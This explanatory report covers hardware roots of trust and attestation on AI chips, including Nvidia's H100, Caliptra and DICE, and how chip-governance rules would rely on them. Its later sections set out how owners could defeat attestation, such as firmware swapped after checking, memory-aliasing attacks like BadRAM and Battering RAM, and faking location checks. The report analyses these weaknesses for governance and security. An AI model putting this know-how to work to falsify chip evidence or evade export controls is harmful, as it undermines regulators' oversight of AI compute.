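# Which root-of-trust bugs break which AI chip governance guarantees

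## What is a root of trust, and how does an AI chip prove what it is running?

A root of trust is the part of a chip that its other security checks depend on and that nothing else checks. It is small, consisting of some hardware and the first code the chip runs after power-on. It lets the chip halt instead of starting firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) that its maker has not approved. It also lets the chip send an outsider a signed report identifying itself and the firmware it is running. Phones, game consoles and servers have had roots of trust for years. Data-centre AI chips have them mainly so that cloud customers can check the machines they rent, but proposals for governing AI chips would have regulators use them too.

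The idea answers a regress. A program can check the next program before starting it, but something must have checked that program too, and so on back to the moment when the power came on. The first link has no predecessor, so people have to trust it for some other reason. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, offer two: nobody can change it after manufacture, and engineers can formally verify it, meaning they prove mathematically that the design meets its specification. (Being unchangeable is a mixed blessing, since the maker can't change it either.)

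### Keys, hashes and fuses

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, 48 bytes for the widely used SHA-384. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second input with the same output. So a hash works as a fingerprint of the data. A *measurement* is the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration, recorded before the chip uses it.

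Digital signatures use a pair of mathematically linked keys. The holder of the private key signs some data, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this private key made the signature and that the data hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't show whose key it was, so the verifier also needs a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. The certificate's signer must be verified too, so certificates are linked in chains. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the chain starts with a root certificate, typically signed with its own key, and the public key in each certificate is used to verify the signature on the next. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate, so whoever checks the chain must already have a trusted copy of the root.

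Some private keys never leave the chip, such as the *device identity key*, which is unique to each chip and proves which chip it is. The manufacturer keeps other private keys, called *authority keys*, and uses them to sign firmware or certificates for many chips.

A report can be out of date even if its signature is valid. If a chip signed an accurate report in January, its owner could record it, change the firmware, and send the same report again in June. To prevent this, the checker sends a new nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, with each request. The chip signs the nonce together with its report, so a report from January won't contain the nonce sent in June.

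One example of a root of trust is CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source design for data-centre processors, GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computation), network cards and drives. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. Its circuit description and firmware are public, and chip designers are supposed to use both without modification, though they remain responsible for physical layout and physical countermeasures. A chip keeps its permanent secrets and settings in fuses, tiny circuit elements that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. Caliptra's fuses include a 512-bit seed for the chip's own secret, a 384-bit hash used to verify the manufacturer's public keys, and a security version number that lets the chip reject outdated firmware.

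The *boot ROM* is the first code a chip runs, and it is fixed in silicon, so it cannot be changed after manufacture. Its main task is to start *secure boot*, in which each stage runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. Under the boot ROM specification for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the ROM receives a bundle containing the firmware, the manufacturer's public keys and the signatures. It hashes the list of keys and stops the boot if the result doesn't match the hash stored in the fuses. It then checks another set of fuses to see whether the manufacturer has retired the key being used, and verifies the signature. The signature covers only a short header, but the header contains a hash of a table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each piece of code, so one signature protects all the code.

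The chip needs the fused hash because the public key comes in the same bundle as the firmware. A forger could sign malicious code with their own key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would verify. But the forger can't change the fuses, so the hash of the enclosed key wouldn't match the fused hash.

Secure boot blocks unapproved code, but it gives an outsider no evidence of what the chip is running. Measurement provides that evidence by recording a hash of the code, though it doesn't block anything. *Attestation* means sending the signed record to a *verifier*, the party or software that checks it. Old firmware with a known vulnerability still carries a valid signature, so signature checking alone will let it run. But its hash differs from the current version's, so a verifier can detect it.

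### The H100, from power-on to running firmware

Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, has all of these parts, though its firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the design from Nvidia's patents and talks, its open-source driver code, and exchanges they intercepted between the software and the chip. A fair amount of their account is therefore inference, and the sources disagree in places.

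The order of events comes from an Nvidia engineer's answers in a developer forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* Four processors start in sequence:

1. The external root of trust, where a board has one. This is a separate chip (Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736) that controls the flash memory where the board stores firmware. It starts first and checks the firmware of the next processor.
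2. The Foundation Security Processor, or FSP, inside the GPU. It has its own boot ROM, which checks the same firmware again.
3. The GPU System Processor, or GSP, which initialises the GPU and manages its resources.
4. The Secure Processor, or SEC2, which decrypts and verifies protected data arriving from outside.

The GSP's firmware takes a roundabout route. It comes packaged with the driver, the software on the host computer that operates the GPU, so the host has to hand it over. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the exchange. The driver waits until FSP has finished its own boot, then sends it one message with the memory address of the firmware, a SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature. FSP verifies the signature and starts this first piece of code, which in turn verifies and loads the resource manager that runs on the GSP from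 then on. A hostile host can withhold the firmware, but altering it should make the check fail. (As with Caliptra, a public key that arrives in the same message proves nothing by itself, so FSP presumably compares it with something it already holds.)

The handoff to SEC2 is less clear. According to the forum thread, the GSP starts SEC2, but this happens inside the GPU, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. It is also not settled which processor signs attestation reports. Gu and colleagues attribute the signing to SEC2, mostly based on Nvidia's patents, but note that Nvidia attributed it to FSP in a 2023 talk. The engineer on the forum places it in a partition of the GSP's firmware. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to trust the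 whole GPU. But the signer's identity matters when assessing what a particular bug would expose, because an attacker who controls the processor with access to the signing key is much closer to forging a report than one who controls some other processor.

These roles also change between generations. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the chain began in SEC2's boot ROM on the earlier Ampere GPUs, and FSP took over that role on Hopper. The documentation describes the same FSP sequence for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, while Gu and colleagues interpret the driver code as adding a way to start the GSP through SEC2. A finding about one generation's root of trust may therefore not apply to the next.

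### Mixing the firmware into the key

If a chip signed every report with one permanent key that any running firmware could use, malicious firmware could sign a report listing the hashes of the approved firmware, and no verifier could tell that the report was false. The DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) standard addresses this by making the key depend on the code.

The starting point is a Unique Device Secret, or UDS, a value different in every chip. Only the root of trust can read it, and only just after a reset. Before handing over control, the root of trust hashes the next piece of code, the First Measured Code or FMC, and combines the hash with the secret. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives two ways of doing so:

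CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. HMAC is a keyed hash, here with the UDS as its key, and according to the standard it protects the UDS better than the plain hash. The result is a new secret, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI), specific to this chip running this code. The root of trust then locks the UDS, wipes any traces of it from memory, passes the CDI to the FMC, and starts the FMC.

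Later stages can repeat the step, each using the secret it received and the hash of whatever comes next:

secret(n+1) = HMAC(secret(n), H(code(n+1)))

If an attacker replaces the FMC with malware, the malware has a different hash and so receives a different CDI. It can't use that CDI to compute the UDS or the old CDI, so it can't obtain any signing key that the chip derived from the old CDI. The drawback is that a legitimate security patch also changes the CDI, so the patched chip comes up with a new key that nobody has vouched for yet.

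The fix is to have a more permanent key sign a certificate for the newer one. In the H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the GPU derives an *attestation key*, which signs reports, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The device identity key, which the factory burned into the fuses, then signs a certificate for the new public attestation key. Because the identity key stays the same for the life of the chip, the certificate links the attestation key to that chip even though the attestation key changes with the measured firmware.

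Caliptra uses a longer certificate chain. According to CHIPS Alliance, a manufacturer identity certifies an owner identity, which certifies a key for the first firmware stage, which certifies a key for the runtime firmware. The keys also depend on the chip's security state, so a chip with its debugging features unlocked has different keys. The owner identity depends on random data that the buyer can burn into spare fuses on delivery, as a defence against someone who stole the chip's secret earlier in the supply chain. This defence helps an honest buyer but not a third party who distrusts the buyer.

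DICE does not measure the engine that does the mixing. The Trusted Computing Group states that changes to that engine need not show up in the CDI, and that the mechanisms guarding it "must be inherently trusted". DICE therefore reduces what must be trusted without measurement to a very small piece of hardware and code.

### One attestation, from request to verdict

The chip and the verifier need a common protocol. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) defines request and response messages that let one component fetch another's certificates, have it sign a challenge, collect its measurements and agree on encryption keys with it. SPDM comes from DMTF, an industry standards body, and isn't specific to Nvidia. In March 2026 DMTF announced that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC had adopted it as ISO/IEC 25706:2026. On the H100, the GSP answers SPDM requests.

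Nvidia built the H100's attestation for confidential computing, which keeps a cloud customer's data hidden even from the company that operates the machine. The customer's software runs on the CPU inside a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Before that software sends anything sensitive to the GPU, the customer needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and in a good state. The verifier can run inside the virtual machine, or the customer can send the evidence to Nvidia's remote attestation service, which returns a signed result, according to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*.

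In the local case, the verifier begins by collecting five certificates:

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | This particular GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The Nvidia authority that signs device identities | The driver |
| Model | The next authority up the chain | The driver |
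| Root | Itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

Without the substitution in the last row, a compromised driver could supply a false chain with its own root at the top, and every signature in it would verify.

From there the procedure runs as follows, in the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues:

1. The verifier checks the signatures up the chain to its own copy of the root. Along the way it asks an online Nvidia service about the *revocation* status of each certificate, that is, whether Nvidia has declared it no longer trusted.
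2. If the chain passes, the verifier requests the attestation report. A fresh nonce in the request rules out an old recording.
3. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component such as firmware or configuration, plus a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
4. The verifier confirms the report's signature using the attestation certificate.
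5. It looks up the reference values for those versions. Nvidia publishes them in signed files, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the GPU's startup firmware), and the verifier checks the certificate chains of these files too.
6. It compares the measurements with the reference values. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The 64 records correspond to hardware registers that the forum thread describes as extendable. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement, so later code can add to the record but can't erase what earlier code put there.

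Revocation replies also need protection from replay, or an attacker could save a "still valid" reply and use it after the certificate was revoked. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the fields in a verdict, includes a field that records whether the nonce in the revocation service's reply matches the nonce in the request. The status can be good, revoked or unknown, and someone has to decide how to treat "unknown".

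If everything passes, software that the customer controls can switch the GPU to its ready state. The GPU won't accept the customer's programs until then. Attestation only supplies evidence, so the software has to make the switch as a separate step. A customer who runs the verifier locally still depends on Nvidia for the root certificate, the revocation status and the reference values.

### When the owner is the adversary

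Ordinary computer security assumes that a device's owner wants it to be secure and will install patches, lock the server room, and report anything odd. Confidential computing already drops part of this assumption, because it treats the company that owns the machine as a potential attacker. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' threat model controls the host's operating system, has physical access to the machine, and can tamper with traffic between the CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the card, or remove it from its slot.

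That is about as close as commercial practice comes to what chip rules would need, but it excludes some attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" in scope for Nvidia, such as inserting a device called an interposer into a connection to read the traffic. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Gu and colleagues explain the physical exclusion by noting that modern GPU packages are dense and layered, and that opening one to probe it has a high chance of destroying the silicon. CHIPS Alliance uses a broader threat model for Caliptra, which includes attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or clock, fire electromagnetic pulses at it, or infer secrets from its power consumption. Like Nvidia's, it excludes attackers who open the package, and it strongly recommends countermeasures against the physical attacks it does cover.

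These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud. An operator who wants a particular customer's data has to attack the machine while it is processing that data, and a dead GPU yields nothing. But an owner trying to get around a chip rule may have thousands of identical chips, can ruin a few in private while practising, and has months to work on the attack. A large enough owner may readily accept the expense of destroying a chip in a failed attempt. A cloud customer whose GPU fails to attest can take the work elsewhere, but an owner with something to hide may prefer such a denial of service. The owner is also the party that the report is about, and owns almost everything around the root of trust, including the host, the driver, the power supply, and the network connection that carries the report.

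## What would AI chip rules rely on the root of trust to guarantee?

Much of the pressure for rules on AI chips comes from US export controls, which restrict where the most advanced chips may go. A chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia can end up in Shanghai, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls, has few reliable ways of finding out. Other proposals are more ambitious. They would have chips stop working without a current licence, or let one government prove to another how much computing went into a model. Between them, these proposals would rely on the root of trust for five guarantees:

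- Identity: this is chip X, and not another chip or a computer imitating it.
- State: it runs approved firmware.
- Location: it is within a given distance of a known place.
- Use limits: it stops without permission.
- Workload claims: it did this computation and no other.

Claims about a chip's identity, state, location and workload are evidence. The chip sends a signed statement, and if something is wrong, people have to respond with an inspection, a fine or a refusal to sell more chips. A *use limit* is enforcement, because the chip itself blocks the computation. A rule can combine evidence and enforcement. For example, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank IAPS, discusses "region locking", in which a chip that can't verify its location shuts down or loses some of its capability.

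### What each guarantee depends on

A chip's evidence is reliable only if its signing key is secret, its measurements are accurate and the verifier is sound. Anyone who copies the key can sign any report they like. If a measurement is wrong, the chip will sign a false report with a key that is still secret. Even when the key and measurements are sound, verification fails if the verifier accepts a replayed old report, trusts the wrong root certificate, or has a vulnerable firmware version on its approved list.

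Enforcement needs checks that the owner can't skip, but it may not need a secret on the chip. Suppose a regulator signs a licence that lets chip X run until 1 March. The chip can verify the signature with a public key stored in its fuses, compare the licence's serial number with its own, and check the date. None of this information is secret, and the key that signs licences is kept elsewhere, so reading all of the chip's memory wouldn't help an attacker forge a licence. However, an attacker who can make the chip skip these checks can run it without a licence.

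A chip can't enforce a licence's expiry date if the owner controls the chip's clock. A licence could instead cover a fixed amount of computation, but then the chip has to keep a count of the computation used that its owner can't reset.

| Guarantee | What must hold on the chip | What must hold elsewhere | Secret on the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only chip X can use its device identity key | The maker certified the right key; the verifier sends a fresh nonce and trusts the right root certificate | Yes, or a physical trait that nobody can copy |
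| State | Everything identity needs; the chip measures firmware before running it; unapproved firmware can't use the attestation key | The verifier's approved list is accurate and leaves out vulnerable versions | Yes |
| Location | Everything identity needs; nobody can separate the key from the hardware that computes | The timing servers are honest and are where the verifier thinks they are; no signal travels faster than the verifier assumes | Yes, or a physical trait that nobody can copy |
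| Use limits | The owner can't skip the check, ignore its result, return to flawed older firmware, or alter the stored public key, serial number, clock or counter | The authority key that signs licences stays secret, and its holder issues licences only to the right chips | Not necessarily |
| Workload claims | Everything state needs; the recording firmware sees all of the chip's work and can't leave any out | The verifier can match the records to the declared computation and knows which chips to ask | Yes |

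Most of the other guarantees in the table depend on identity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme to show inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen and then asking a powered-on chip to attest cryptographically, which a non-working replica can't do. Each chip also needs its own key, because if all chips shared one, a single compliant chip could produce attestations for many smuggled ones.

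Workload claims require the most from the root of trust, mainly because of the words "and no other". Recording a computation may be enough to show that a chip did it. Showing that the chip did nothing else requires a recorder that captures everything the chip does over the whole period and can't be bypassed. The H100's attestation report covers firmware and configuration, not the computations the chip runs, so an approved GPU can run a forbidden training job as easily as a permitted one. Even a complete record covers only the chips that a regulator knows about.

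### How timing limits where a chip can be

GPS is the obvious way to locate something, but the chip would be relying on a radio signal that its owner can fake, with equipment that costs about $200 according to IAPS. GPS reception inside a data centre is also poor. Delay-based checking uses the speed of light instead. It needs some *landmarks*, which are servers at known positions, and works like this:

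1. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark notes the arrival time, then checks the signature and the certificates behind it.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half the elapsed time counts:

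maximum distance = 200 km/ms × (round-trip time ÷ 2) = 100 km for each millisecond of round trip

The round trip also includes the time the chip spends signing. The landmark can leave that time in, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

IAPS works through an example with real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo answers in 9.33 ms, so it is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A chip in Shanghai answers in 48.48 ms, so it could be anywhere within 4,848 km. That circle contains much of China and all of Japan, so the timing can't rule out China, but it doesn't show that the chip is there either.

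A fast answer proves that the chip is near the landmark. Delaying the answer only enlarges the circle the chip could be in, so an owner can't use delay to make a chip in a forbidden country appear to be outside it. This suits a regulator who only wants to know that chips are *not* in that country. But answers can be slow even when the owner doesn't delay them. IAPS gives an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai of about 356 ms, nearly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava. By the formula, 356 ms allows a distance of 35,600 km, which is farther than any two places on Earth are apart. The check can therefore show that a chip is outside a forbidden country only if a landmark is close to the chip and has a good connection to it.

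Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie inside all of their circles. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented cloud GPU in which the timings excluded 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and accepted the true one. One of the 169 servers that responded had an impossibly short round trip for its registered distance, apparently because its operator had registered the wrong position. The other servers exposed this mistake, but an attacker who controls landmarks could register false positions on purpose. IAPS cites work in which control of a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km.

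IAPS worries that an owner could make the answer arrive too soon by using dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that can be leased for private use and avoids the detours and congestion of the internet. How much this helps the owner depends on how the verifier uses the timings. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a perfectly straight private cable would cut the round trip from 48 ms to about 14 ms. This would fool a verifier who had noticed that only chips in Japan usually answer within 20 ms. But the formula already assumes a straight cable with no delays, so it would still give a circle with a radius of about 1,360 km, which reaches Shanghai.

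To beat the formula, an attacker needs a signal that travels faster than light does in fibre, such as a radio or laser link through air or space. IAPS doubts that this is practical, because switching between fibre and another medium adds delay. A cautious verifier can use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no attacker can beat and which allows 150 km per millisecond of round trip, but this causes more false alarms. The honest chip in Tokyo would then get a circle of about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. From some experiments with real timings, IAPS guessed that the stricter rule might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time.

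### Why the timing means nothing without identity

The clock measures the distance to whatever answered. Only the signature connects that to a particular chip.

Suppose the owner moves the GPU to Shanghai and leaves a small computer in Tokyo. If the key is still locked inside the GPU, the small computer has to forward each nonce to Shanghai and wait for the signature, which makes the round trip measurably longer. It can't collect signatures in advance because the nonces are unpredictable. But if the owner has copied the key onto the small computer, it can sign immediately. The landmark then receives a valid signature after a short round trip and calculates the distance to the small computer instead of the GPU.

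Malicious firmware threatens the location guarantee less than the state guarantee. As long as the key can't leave the chip, firmware can't shorten the signal's trip, even if it falsifies other information. Firmware that can read the key and send it elsewhere could defeat the location check, but in that case the identity guarantee has already failed. The key also has to be inside the part that does the computing. If it were in a separate security chip on the circuit board, the owner could leave that chip in Tokyo and ship the rest.

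*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes doing without a key, because a key could be copied. The method relies on small manufacturing differences that make nominally identical GPUs behave slightly differently. A program makes parts of the GPU race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they do so serves as a fingerprint. Before the chip is sold, the verifier records its fingerprints for many random starting values, or seeds. Later, the verifier asks for the fingerprint for one of those seeds, which serves the same purpose as a nonce.

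In a small but promising test on 24 H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs gave 100%. Tee and Happel had not yet tested whether fingerprints survive changes in temperature or years of use, or whether an attacker could simulate a GPU well enough to fake its fingerprint.

The timing may be a bigger problem. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier must subtract from the response time to work out the distance. An attacker who finished the run 1% sooner would gain 29 ms, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and mention overclocking (running the chip faster than its rated speed) as one way an attacker might do it. A signature check doesn't have this weakness because the verifier doesn't need to subtract anything.

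### Fleet Intelligence

A commercial product already offers the identity and state guarantees. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators, and it now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. An agent (a small program on the host computer) sends readings such as temperature and power use to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Converge Digest, the service also checks the GPU's firmware using root-of-trust certificates and Nvidia's remote attestation service. However, a summary on daily.dev lists this integrity check as supported only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs.

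It also offers a rough location. Nvidia promised at launch to indicate the country where a chip is operating, according to Wccftech. Avellar and Grunewald describe the method as delay-based, with Nvidia running the servers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

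On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the US, companies whose business is renting out GPUs, but gave no start date. The records are meant for BIS audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). This changes the security problem because a neocloud that has diverted GPUs has a reason to fool the tool, unlike an operator who installs it to keep track of its own. Signed reports from the GPU can withstand a dishonest host, at least in principle. The ordinary readings deserve less trust because they pass through software on a computer that the operator controls. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, which lets operators see what it collects but doesn't show a regulator that they are running it unmodified.

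Nvidia is also the seller, the certificate authority and the operator of the servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. (It also concludes that location checks would help enforcement but have significant shortcomings.)

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed its version in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification"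 of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

This need not involve the root of trust, because the definition includes physical measures such as periodic on-site audits. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), inspections, company attestations (statements by the company, not reports signed by a chip) or location pings would each satisfy the bill. The Commerce Department could therefore implement the whole Act without using any of the cryptography described here, or it could make delay-based checks standard. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay-based checks would cost under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, and note that someone has already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

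The Act also seems to avoid use limits. In *The Chip Security Act*, the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that says the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, though the wording may differ between versions of the bill. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Those licences would be use limits if the chips enforced them.

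As of early December 2026, Congress had neither enacted nor dropped the Act. In November, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed adding a group of chip-export bills to the defence bill, without naming them. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them.

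### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most complete proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It would offer all five guarantees, but nobody has yet built the full system. The design seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All instructions and data entering or leaving the enclosure pass through the guarantee processor, as a workload claim requires. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, adding up records from many chips without revealing the details. It could also refuse to pass on work that breaks a rule or lacks a licence.

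If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secrets it protects, including the key that signs the chip's claims. Wiping the key prevents false evidence, but it wouldn't stop someone from using the AI chip for forbidden work afterwards. The design therefore has an optional second response, which destroys the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

Petrie and colleagues would also have the guarantee processor block the chip unless it installs a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. This keeps security fixes and rules current, and makes it hard for an owner to stay on an old version with a known flaw. Whoever can approve an update would also have enormous power, since the same process can change the rules on every chip. The approver could be the chip's owner or a group of states that have to agree.

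The enclosure would have to resist attacks by governments, which is far more than manufacturers promise for today's GPUs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a narrower version that only checks location might take one or two years to develop, plus a year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. In the full design, the tamper response would be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a malicious update could destroy every chip that installed it.

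## How can a chip's evidence be false while its keys stay secret?

A valid signature on an attestation report shows which key signed it, but not whether the report is true. An attacker can leave the key inside the chip and still mislead the verifier in four ways:

- The chip measures approved firmware and then runs something else.
- The genuine key signs a false measurement, because the attacker has taken over firmware that can use the key or has changed the record that the firmware signs.
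- The report is accurate but describes a different machine from the one doing the work.
- The verifier accepts a report that it should reject.

Most of the demonstrated attacks below target AMD's server CPUs, not AI chips. The clearest case of firmware changing after it has been checked is in Caliptra, which chip designers can build into GPUs.

### Firmware that changes after the check

Checking firmware and loading it are separate operations. If another component can write to the memory that holds the firmware, it can change the firmware between the two. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use bug. The usual defence is to copy the firmware into memory that only the root of trust can write to, and then check the copy.

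Caliptra's boot ROM has a bug of this kind, CVE-2026-11835. It affects ROM versions 2.1.0 through 2.1.1, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2026-11835 Detail*, 2026). The chip's designer sets aside an area of memory to hold new firmware for checking, but during updates the ROM didn't confirm that the address it received was in that area. An attacker could direct the ROM to unprotected memory and alter the firmware after the check. Attestation would still report the hash of the firmware that had passed.

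This probably defeats DICE as well. If the chip derives the next secret from a hash taken before the swap, the malware gets the approved firmware's secret, and with it the use of the approved attestation key. The verifier would then see the right hash under the right signature. (The database entry doesn't discuss key derivation, so this is an inference.)

The bug exists only in "subsystem mode", available since Caliptra 2.0, in which Caliptra's core works alongside a second microcontroller, the MCU. To exploit it, an attacker must already have taken over the MCU's firmware, and the MCU must be able to write to unprotected memory that Caliptra can also reach. Caliptra is supposed to verify the MCU's firmware, so owning the chip doesn't automatically give an attacker control of that firmware.

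Another bug might let an owner take over the MCU. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes an error in the firmware that Caliptra's core runs after booting. The firmware misread a function's result, which let an attacker bypass the verification of new MCU firmware during an update without a restart. The bug affects runtime firmware 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0, and its severity score is 7.2 out of 10, or "high". On a chip with both bugs, an owner could perhaps use CVE-2026-5818 to take over the MCU and CVE-2026-11835 to swap Caliptra's own firmware. This combination is a guess based on the two descriptions, not a demonstrated attack. A manufacturer can fix the runtime firmware with an update, but it can't change the ROM in chips it has already made.

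The Caliptra project scored the ROM bug at 5.6, or "medium", and as of early August 2026 NVD had not added a score. The project assumed serious damage to the chip's integrity and none to any other system. That may be fair for a company protecting its own servers. Under a chip rule, though, most of the harm would be to another system, because a verifier elsewhere would be relying on the false report.

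It is unclear whether any AI chip on the market contains the affected ROM. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the hardware design for Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025 and listed Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD as partners, but a partner doesn't necessarily have a product that contains that version. Dark Reading (2024) reported that the first chips with any version of Caliptra would appear in 2026. The affected code listed in OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) includes snapshots from February and March 2026. Chips usually take many months to go from finished design to customers, so probably few affected chips, if any, are in service.

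To find out whether a chip has the flawed ROM, a regulator would need the ROM version from the manufacturer. As CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* explains, the ROM and the updatable firmware have separate version numbers, so a chip with the newest firmware may still have the flawed ROM.

### When the genuine key signs a false measurement

Caliptra takes only some measurements itself. Its CHIPS Alliance specification requires the rest of the chip to measure the code and configuration it boots and to pass the results to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. If compromised firmware elsewhere on the chip loads malware and passes on the hash of an approved program, Caliptra will sign that hash. The compromised firmware can't erase its own measurement, which an earlier stage recorded. But if the attacker exploited a bug in approved firmware, that measurement will match the approved value.

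An attacker who takes over the processor that signs reports could presumably go further and have it sign any measurement they chose. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes academic findings that might let an attacker run code on the AMD Security Processor, the root of trust in AMD's server CPUs. The attack needs physical access. AMD doesn't promise to resist physical attacks, but it began releasing fixes in December 2025.

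Other researchers got AMD's security processor to sign false reports without running any code on it. They attacked SEV-SNP, the AMD feature that protects confidential virtual machines from the company operating the server. When a virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes the machine's initial contents, and it later signs a report containing that hash. Until then, it keeps the hash in the server's main memory, encrypted with a key that never leaves the security processor.

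The encryption hides the hash but doesn't detect whether someone has replaced it. If an attacker saves the encrypted hash of an approved virtual machine and writes it over the encrypted hash of a malicious one, the copy will decrypt properly and the security processor will sign it. The main obstacle to this attack is the Reverse Map Table, which records who may write to each block of memory. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published at least four ways to get past it.

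*BadRAM*, an attack from December 2024, exploited the fact that the processor relies on the size recorded in a memory module. If the recorded size is wrong, two addresses can lead to the same memory, so an attacker can change a protected block through an address that the table leaves open. According to De Meulemeester and Wilke's *BadRAM* (2025), the attack costs about $10 and requires access to the module only once. After that, the attacker can work remotely, according to Kaspersky's *BadRAM*. AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at startup, as some of Intel's equivalent products already did.

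In 2025 the same team got around that check with *Battering RAM*. This uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory. It behaves normally at startup and creates the duplicate addresses later. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight*, it costs less than $50 and works only with the older DDR4 type of memory, and the researchers used it to have AMD's security processor attest a virtual machine with a backdoor as genuine. It worked on fully updated AMD systems, according to the talk abstract on cysecstream (2026). (On Intel's SGX, the same board also let them extract a key.)

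Neither Intel nor AMD treated this as a defect. TechRadar reported that both companies said they hadn't designed these protections to resist physical attacks. TEE.fail, an attack described in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), did something similar with newer DDR5 memory. AMD ruled out a fix on the same grounds in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This is a problem for a chip regulator because the owner can open the server whenever they like.

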